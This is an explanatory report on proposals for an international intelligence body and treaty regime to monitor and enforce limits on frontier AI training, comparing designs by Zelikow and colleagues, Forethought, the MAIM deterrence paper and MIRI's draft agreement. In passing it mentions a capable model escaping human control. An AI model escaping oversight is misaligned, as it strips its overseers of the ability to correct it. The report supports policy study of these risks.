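# Proposals for a multinational signals intelligence body to monitor AI development and enforce safety agreements

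## What is proposed, and the background it needs

A multinational signals intelligence body for AI safety is a proposed international organisation that would look for breaches of an agreement limiting dangerous AI development. The states that signed the agreement would pool what their spy agencies intercept. The organisation's staff would search this material for signs of forbidden work and report what they found, which would trigger sanctions against the offender. "Five Eyes for AI" is the natural shorthand, after the alliance in which the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted material. People who favour the idea concede that it could threaten privacy and be misused, since equipment for finding hidden data centres can also collect other communications, such as a trade union's e-mail.

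The idea has been sketched briefly, but no full design seems to have been published. The nearest detailed text is *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under it, states would continue their own spying and give their findings to a division of the treaty's agency. Each party would also have to use its "national technical means", which are a state's own remote methods of checking a treaty, such as satellites and interception, and could not interfere with anyone else's. Scholars of AI governance have mostly drawn on other models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists their precedents, which include the civil aviation and climate science bodies, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements, but not intelligence alliances.

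The agreement that such a body would enforce does not exist either. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The system was still not running in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). That month in Shenzhen, the two presidents also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance,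 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Five Eyes signals intelligence agencies already treat AI as part of their remit. In June 2026 they jointly warned that AI models able to cripple governments and businesses were months away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. The warning urged leaders to defend themselves against cyberattack, a very different task from enforcing a treaty.

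### Signals intelligence and its relatives

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence gained by intercepting communications and other electronic emissions. Communications include calls, e-mails and messages, along with records of who contacted whom and when. Other emissions include radar pulses and the data a missile transmits in flight. Agencies collect both through antennas, cable taps, satellites and hacked computers.

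Besides intercepting communications, states can use satellite images, human sources and open sources. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Human sources are insiders who share information. Open sources are public documents such as planning permits, job advertisements, company accounts and research papers. If a large windowless building goes up beside a new substation, an image shows its size and the permit may name an owner, but only an insider or an intercepted conversation is likely to show that the engineers there are training a forbidden model rather than running a video service.

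Another advantage of interception is that it doesn't require access to a site. The main alternative is on-site inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question employees and check the hardware by hand. Such inspectorates exist for other technologies. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, while the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague has about 100 officials. Inspectors do best at sites a government has declared, so the argument for adding intelligence begins with undeclared sites, though other methods have been proposed for these too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute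 (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to superintelligence, would address the risk of covert projects with audits of chip suppliers, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers.

### Why rivals need verification

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Friendly parties can sometimes do without it, but rivals in a race need it because each may want everyone to slow down and still fear being the only one who does. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

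Suppose a state would gain G by cheating, others would catch it with probability p, and it would lose L if caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless p × L is larger than G. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter cheating. An intelligence body would raise the chance of detection, while sanctions increase the penalty.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* builds a fuller model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Each state first chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry. In each period until AGI arrives, it then decides whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the threat of detection deters a state that cheats in order to get there first. Penalties also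 lose force once AGI looks imminent, because little time remains to apply them. The proposed body would therefore be weakest when it was most needed if its reports took a year to lead to sanctions.

In the same model, a state whose AI industry is opaque even to its own government cannot prove that it is complying. Interception may catch a state that cheats, but it does little to clear an honest one, because a state that cheats competently would also produce no suspicious intercepts.

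Disputes over how much checking is enough have wrecked agreements before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests stalled in early 1963 over the number of yearly inspections. Washington wanted seven and Moscow would accept three. The treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. Daley warns that in AI agreements, every added degree of assurance also exposes more secrets, so a side that asks for certainty is also asking to see a great deal of other information. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

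Some dispute that slowing AI development requires a deal with rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by thirteen to fourteen if they could not learn from American models and methods. If so, slowing American development would also slow China's, and Washington could regulate alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that a unilateral slowdown does not work. The ChinaTalk estimate weakens the case for a treaty meant to preserve a lead more than the case for one meant to stop anyone from crossing a danger line, because a follower fourteen months behind would still reach that line.

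### Why large training runs are a possible target

A trained AI model is a computer file, so thieves can copy it and carry it across borders undetected. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through it while adjusting its internal numbers. But at the frontier, this takes expensive equipment and energy, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a case for international institutions on these requirements.

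Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is the usual measure of a training run's size, and most treaty proposals use it to set their thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects these thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in a special risk class, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Most of the treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵.

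The spread matters a great deal to anyone who has to find violators. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the unit for counting AI hardware, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training and draws up to 700 watts. If it sustains a third of that speed in practice, one chip performs about 10²¹ operations in 35 days.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | H100 chips for a 35-day run | Power for the chips alone |
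|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 | 0.7 kilowatts |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, PauseAI | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's executive order | 100,000 | 70 megawatts |

The top row of the table corresponds to an industrial site with the electricity demand of a town, and the bottom row to a machine that fits under a desk. Remote monitoring could plausibly detect the site but has no realistic chance of detecting the machine, so a treaty with a very low threshold would have to rely on controlling the chips themselves.

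Few firms can supply advanced AI chips, which makes it more feasible to monitor and restrict them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Scholefield and colleagues quote earlier research that describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can notice it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and it can be counted.

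Each of those advantages could weaken. High-end chips usually sit together in large data centres for efficiency, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods notes that they don't have to. China is building its own chip supply, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says it is many years behind. Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets more dangerous models through every year. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review their thresholds at least annually, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest doing so as often as every couple of months.

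Still, a numerical limit is easier to enforce than a verbal definition. Bello (2026) observes in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that Trump's executive order of September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as everything the law already called artificial intelligence. Under that definition, a treaty against superintelligence would either ban every chatbot or fail to ban anything specific.

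### Four designs behind one phrase

"Five Eyes for AI" could describe at least four organisations, and joining them would cost a state very different things.

The lightest option is a sharing pact between national agencies. Each state collects its own intelligence and shares what it chooses, as the Five Eyes do. If British analysts suspect a data centre abroad, Britain tells its partners, and each government draws its own conclusion. Members give up little and can stop sharing whenever they like.

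In a common analysis centre, officials from several states work in one building, read the same reports and write one assessment, so their governments argue from the same account of the facts. But the centre has only the information its members send, and a member that dislikes where an inquiry is heading can withhold what it has. The agency in *Article X* is closest to this design.

A body that collected its own signals intelligence would run its own antennas, satellites or cable taps, so no member could cut off its information. But some state would have to host the equipment and let international staff intercept communications on its soil. The body would also have to compete with national agencies for code-breakers.

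The strongest version of the body could also punish breaches and would be supranational, meaning that its decisions would bind its member states. In an intergovernmental organisation, by contrast, each state keeps control over its own decisions. The European Union is the standard example of a supranational organisation. If a supranational AI body found a breach, every member would have to impose the sanctions, even on an ally or its own largest company.

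The words "set off" in the basic outline of the idea leave this choice unclear. If a report triggers sanctions automatically, the body needs binding powers. If ministers decide how to respond, an analysis centre is enough, but sanctions then depend on whether ministers act. A centre that relies on its members' intelligence could also, in principle, issue binding findings, because it doesn't need its own antennas to do so.

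### Six questions for every case

International bodies have pooled intelligence, run sensors, sent inspectors and imposed sanctions, though rarely all at once. We can compare them with the proposed body by asking six questions about their records.

1. Who belongs? Allies can share freely, but a club of allies would mostly be watching outsiders who never signed anything. A treaty that includes the rivals has the reverse trouble, because their officials would sit beside the people spying on them. The choice is already a diplomatic irritant. When the United States and nine partners signed an accord on AI supply chains in November 2026, VOA reported, China's foreign ministry objected to closed groupings in the field.

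2. Who collects? If national agencies do, the states with the largest ones decide which breaches come to light. Membership of an alliance does not guarantee a view of an ally's laboratories either. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, and Bello still urges it to join the EU in demanding sight of unreleased models.

3. Who sees the raw data? A finished report might say that a certain firm is training above the limit. The intercepts behind it also reveal how the agency listened, and they may contain the firm's trade secrets.

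4. Who judges a breach? Analysts can establish that a site draws 70 megawatts. Whether the work inside breaks the agreement is a further step, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of a regime in which weaker states get a seat and a complaint form but no authority to inspect, verify or define compliance.

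5. Who punishes? The body itself might, or its members together, or each member as it pleases. Trager and colleagues would leave the penalty to trade: states certified as meeting international standards would have to restrict commerce in AI products with states that are not.

6. Who watches the body? National agencies answer to national courts and parliaments, with mixed results. International organisations usually enjoy immunity from their members' courts, so an engineer whose messages such a body had collected by mistake might have nowhere to complain.

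## AI proposals that rely on allied intelligence services

Besides the draft treaty that contains *Article X*, four proposals rely on intelligence services to find dangerous AI projects, but none would create a multinational interception agency. Two begin with America's closest allies. A third leaves each great power to do its own spying. The fourth and most ambitious would put most advanced AI chips under an international organisation whose members could shut the chips down.

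### A defence centre for two allies

The most modest of the four proposals, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), leaves out enforcement. It argues that the United States and its partners need a joint enterprise to assess AI threats and prepare countermeasures. The enterprise would study what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and what might happen if a capable model escaped human control. The paper calls this "coalition defence", by a coalition of a few governments able to do highly secret work together, starting with the American and British ones.

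The threat assessment would begin with government teams, helped by AI companies, building models designed to cause terrible harm and testing them under precautions like those used for the most dangerous pathogens. The teams would add information that companies lack, such as classified reports and police data. Building such a model would show them what traces the work leaves, and intelligence agencies could then look for the same traces abroad. For example, if a team learned that a model for designing pathogens needs an unusual set of laboratory records, agencies could treat an intercepted order for those records as a lead.

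*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to attempt forbidden research, then use informants and interception to monitor them, as they did in past searches for secret weapons programmes. Looking for technical traces instead might catch a group nobody suspected, but the method is awkward for a body that enforces a ban, because its staff would need permission to build the systems they were policing.

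Zelikow and his co-authors would keep civilians in charge. In 2024 two AI safety institutes had the lead, one in Britain's science department and the other in the US Department of Commerce. Both have since been renamed. They had agreed to work together and were already testing unreleased models from three companies. That October, a presidential memorandum also made the American institute a hub for classified work with the security agencies. Zelikow and his co-authors prefer civilian leadership because rules on sharing military technology tend to obstruct multinational work, and because the best AI researchers come from many countries, so enough of them must believe that the project protects more than one country.

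This is close to the common analysis centre described earlier, but without the sanctions. National agencies would collect the intelligence, each government would keep control of its own regulation, and there would be no agreement to breach. The paper also warns that extending the enterprise to the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex". That alliance grew out of wartime cooperation on signals intelligence, and the paper treats it mainly as a lesson in how countries learn to trust each other with secrets.

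### A club that owns the technology

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, proposes that a group of allied countries build AGI together and stop everyone else from doing so. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, chosen because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan could join later but not as a founder, which Forethought hopes would make it easier for China to join too.

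Voting power would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be offered in stages to other countries and, without voting rights, to companies. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

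Enforcement counts as a major decision, which requires a two-thirds majority. No such majority is possible without the American votes, so the members could never formally act against the United States. As a remedy, Forethought proposes placing half the project's computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it. But the other founders would have to learn that the United States was cheating before they pressed a switch, and the draft treaty provides neither inspectors nor shared intelligence for that purpose.

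Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Under the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, a training run of that size would use a million chips for 35 days and draw 700 megawatts. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they had verifiably stayed below the limit and not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. They could then buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and share in the profits, and the members would promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. A country that lost its standing would lose all AI-related trade. The draft does not assign anyone to verify compliance, so the founders' spy agencies would probably do it, and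 their governments would then vote on a trade ban using reports that the accused country could not read. The record of sanctions against North Korea, Iran and buyers of AI chips offers evidence on whether such exclusion changes a government's behaviour.

Forethought concedes that the founding group it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to prevent one nation from making decisions about AGI alone. It also lists the exclusion of China as a drawback, since that could lead to racing or conflict.

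### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, helped write the essay on coalition defence and, three months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan that needs no shared institution. It argues that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Each power would therefore threaten to wreck any project that came too close, and the threat would hold all of them back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

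*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that begins with espionage. A state would read the workplace messages and personal devices of a rival's AI developers to learn what they were building. It could then covertly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power systems, or, as a later resort, bomb the data centre. The last step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, the spying would be easy because one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most companies.

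*Superintelligence Strategy* advises against trying to keep the strongest states out of AI companies' systems. It argues that companies should protect their models from terrorists and rogue employees, but that security good enough to stop a superpower would take years and drive away foreign talent. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), some leakage is useful because it lets each side see that the other has not made a bid for dominance.

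This kind of standoff can begin without a treaty. Proponents hope states would later add inspections, joint off-switches and AI inspectors that could check a data centre and report only whether it complied. Until then, each state would collect its own evidence, judge it and enforce its own decision, with no body to hear appeals.

Critics have focused on whether the spying would work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways it could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack what was really a national cloud service. Or it might monitor chips and buildings but miss a better algorithm. Arnold's example of the second failure is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations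 in January 2025. He adds that a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its advances, so the rival can't tell whether the spying is meant for reassurance or theft.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it needs inspections to detect. MIRI also thinks the suggested red line, AI systems doing AI research without humans, comes too late. It would rather draw the line at chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily, even if that means losing some benefits of advanced AI.

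Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a doctrine of sabotage. That is fair, but it doesn't resolve the circular problem MIRI describes. In the early years, a government would still have to choose between sabotage and waiting based on its own intercepts. The proposed body has an advantage here because mistaken sanctions, unlike an attack on a data centre, can be reversed.

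Researchers also disagree about how precisely red lines must be defined. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, with AI progress, which a state can make in steps too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter too. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the power grid. Vague lines would work less well for the proposed body, since governments would find it hard to justify sanctions for breaking an unwritten rule.

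Attribution is less of a problem for MAIM than for most kinds of deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could help an attacker imitate another country's methods, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage stops a project whoever carried it out, so nobody needs to know who did. But a victim that blamed the wrong country could still start a war with it. The argument also wouldn't help a treaty body, which would have to name the offender before anyone could impose sanctions.

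The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing might risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. Washington has said little about how it would respond to attacks on AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy, with set responses to theft and sabotage, among the significant gaps in American policy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that clear escalation ladders and inspections would make the danger smaller than in an unmanaged race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that a race is dangerous, warning that it would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

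Sabotage may also achieve less than the theory requires. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can replace a corrupted model with an earlier saved copy. Sabotage would therefore only delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but say that protecting its project would slow it down and expose its intentions.

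Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but by his estimates sabotage is far from the automatic outcome its proponents describe. RAND researchers have suggested less dangerous approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war, while Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI industry harder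 to disrupt, so that an attacker would gain less.

### An organisation its members can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, combines the threat of sabotage with a strong institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. This organization would hold most advanced chips at a few secure sites, track new chips from the factory, supervise all large-scale AI research, and monitor how its own AI systems interacted with the outside world. It is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 placed the heavy industry of recent enemies under a common executive. As in that community, member governments and a parliament would act as checks. Of the four proposals, only this one centres on a supranational body.

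The organisation would punish breaches in stages, first withdrawing access to its best models and eventually to computing power. Members would hold separate powers in case someone captured the organisation or it protected an offender. Roughly 30 percent of members, acting together, could remotely switch off a group of chips. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

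The low threshold prevents a great power from shielding its own project with the help of a few friendly governments, but it also allows nine governments with a grievance to halt harmless work until they get what they want. The larger difficulty is persuading the United States, which has far more chips than anyone else, to hand them over. Under the strategy, France, Britain and other willing states would apply pressure by announcing that certain AI developments outside a common framework threatened their survival. They would offer cooperation, but also warn both allies and rivals of responses that could escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, missile strikes.

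Side by side, the answers to the six questions look like this:

| | Zelikow and colleagues | Forethought | Hendrycks and colleagues | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | US and UK, others case by case | Nine founders, others may buy in | Nobody | Any willing state, ideally every AI power |
| Who collects? | National agencies | Not specified | Each state for itself | The organisation and its members |
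| Who sees raw data? | Cleared staff | Not specified | The state that collected it | Whoever collected it |
| Who judges a breach? | No agreement to breach | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Each state for itself | Member votes, or a state alone |
| Who punishes? | Nobody | Members, through trade | Each state, through sabotage | The organisation, a minority of members or a single state |
| Who watches the body? | National institutions | Founders with kill switches | There is no body | Members with off-switches |

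### Whether allies should go first

One argument for starting with a small group is speed. Forethought cites Intelsat as evidence that small groups reach agreement sooner, and thinks middle powers would get better terms if they organised before talking to Washington. Zelikow and his co-authors add that universal controls have a poor record, citing the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years after the first atomic bombs to reach their first nuclear agreement. Another argument is secrecy, because each new member of an intelligence-sharing body brings more people who might leak, and an exposed source may be lost.

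But allies do not always share what they know. Zelikow and his co-authors recall that American and British scientists worked closely on the wartime atomic bomb before the relationship broke down and needed repair. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and it was not fully restored until 1958. A government that thinks it is about to gain a decisive technology has a strong reason to stop sharing information about it with its allies.

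An alliance without China can spy on Chinese laboratories, but a treaty between rivals also has to show Beijing that American laboratories are keeping to the limit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that some foreign governments might risk nuclear war to stop a country they believed was about to gain lasting control over world affairs. Forethought proposes a promise to outsiders not to use AI against their sovereignty. Delaney doubts that Washington could make such a promise binding, because the usual international pressure would not work on a state that nobody could resist.

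Forethought's plan and MAIM also conflict on secrecy. Forethought wants security strong enough to keep non-members from stealing the project's models. Hendrycks and his co-authors think some exposure keeps rivals calm, and Arnold judges that China can penetrate American laboratories more easily than the United States can penetrate Chinese ones. Beijing may therefore get some reassurance now from spying on American laboratories. A well-guarded allied project would remove that reassurance and, unless it admitted Chinese inspectors, offer no substitute.

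Adding wider groups around a small allied core might help. Zelikow and his co-authors would welcome China into a group of AI chip suppliers while keeping the secret work between allies. Similarly, countries that plan nuclear defence together also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004. But a suppliers' group controls exports and doesn't inspect its members' laboratories. Forethought's proposal offers membership, but even if China bought every share on sale, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision, and no say among the founders.

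A small group could include rivals as well as allies. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look alike, and inspecting one means prying into the secrets of both. Instead of a universal treaty, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI recognisable. Membership would depend on what a state or company can build, so rivals could join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement similarly puts the United States and China in the lead.

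The allied proposals don't separate the question of how many states should belong from the question of whether China should be one of them. Allies could sensibly start without China on work that accuses nobody, such as learning what traces a forbidden project leaves and agreeing how to protect each other's sources. But if an allied body's findings could cut a country off from trade, any accusation against China would come from states competing with it, and China couldn't check the evidence.

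The allies would also have trouble judging one another's compliance. If Chinese laboratories trail American ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, American companies would be the first to reach any limit on AI capability. The first serious breach could well happen in California, and the other members would then have to report the United States, the ally whose intelligence they depend on most.

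## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

To address the weaknesses of an allied club, MIRI proposes putting the United States and China in charge together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives a fuller version of the treaty that contains *Article X*, with a commentary on every article and an appendix on finding hidden chips. The treaty seems to give state intelligence services a more detailed role than any other published AI treaty.

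The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. The drafters think that superintelligence built with present methods could well kill everyone, which is why some articles are so strict. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower could use the same mechanisms to enforce a higher limit.

### What the treaty would ban

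The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would not. To get permission, the developer would submit its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

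The upper limit is well below the computation leading developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI counts about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. MIRI set the limit low to allow for better algorithms and because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared building open to inspection. Sixteen chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a university group could work unsupervised with that many, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips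 from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the treaty.

The most contentious articles restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that limits on chips alone would fail as algorithms improved.

### Two governments in charge

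An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would set the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor training and collect information. The Council could act only if both governments agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

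Other states could join and make suggestions but would have no vote, even on amendments, which would take effect once the Council's members agreed. The United States and China could each block any decision, so the treaty would be intergovernmental for them. Members such as France or India would have to accept rules they could not vote on, which would make it close to supranational for them. The drafters argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions quick. They expect the Council to grow, and acknowledge that states with large armies or economies will sign only if the terms suit them.

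### What states would hand over

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would declare to the technical body the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where it had them. It would update the declaration every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

A division of the technical body would receive whatever secret intelligence governments chose to send, but governments would have no general duty to send any. Article X has each party use its satellites and interception to check on the others, though the agreement's commentary says it "stops short of imposing an obligation to surveil". The clearest duty to report is in Article IV, under which a party that discovers a forbidden run must tell the technical body and halt the run. Since a state can normally halt only what happens on its own territory, this duty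 seems to apply only to runs at home. A government that learned of a breach abroad from an intercepted call could keep quiet to protect its source or a friendly government.

The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. That conflicts with originator control, the rule that an agency may not pass on intelligence without the consent of the agency that supplied it. If Britain reported an intercept about a Chinese laboratory, China would be entitled to read the report and might work out how Britain got the intercept. Britain would probably tell the United States privately and send the technical body a vague summary or nothing. The drafters cite originator control as a possible model for protecting researchers' private details, but don't explain how it could coexist with unfiltered sharing.

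The drafters also considered having the technical body collect its own intelligence, but decided against it. They argue that an intelligence service good enough to reassure governments would be unprecedented, and that states afraid of superintelligence would spy on each other anyway. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, using their own agencies as well as everything the technical body knew, so they would depend on the shared body less than other governments would.

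Whistleblowers might reveal some of the information that governments withhold, since even a closely guarded state project needs many staff, some of whom may fear superintelligence. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, treat as void any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offer asylum to them and their families.

### From suspicion to force

A government that suspected a violation would first raise it with the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Council could order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

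The Council could order an inspection only by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block one of an American site. The Council's other decisions also require consensus, presumably including any finding that a state has broken the treaty. If so, neither country could formally be found in violation without its own consent, though both would take part in judging every other state.

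After finding a breach, the Council could demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls "Protective Actions". Outside emergencies, states would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. A state could do this without the Council's permission, but it would need "credible evidence", which the draft does not define. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

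The draft agreement defines any unauthorised development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 without permission could therefore expose its country to a lawful attack under the treaty, if lesser measures had failed. The drafters want the threat in writing because they think clear consequences deter better, and because written rules can also restrain the attacker.

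Attacks on AI facilities are already happening. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that Ukrainian drones have caused considerable damage at three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, even if both had signed the agreement.

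Under the draft, deterrence between the two leading powers would rest mostly on mutual spying and the threat of force. This resembles the standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the draft improves on it by adding inspectors at declared sites and a timetable for governments to talk before they act. MIRI criticised that earlier plan, arguing that a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect. Its own draft addresses this problem for declared data centres but not for hidden ones.

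### The chips that would escape

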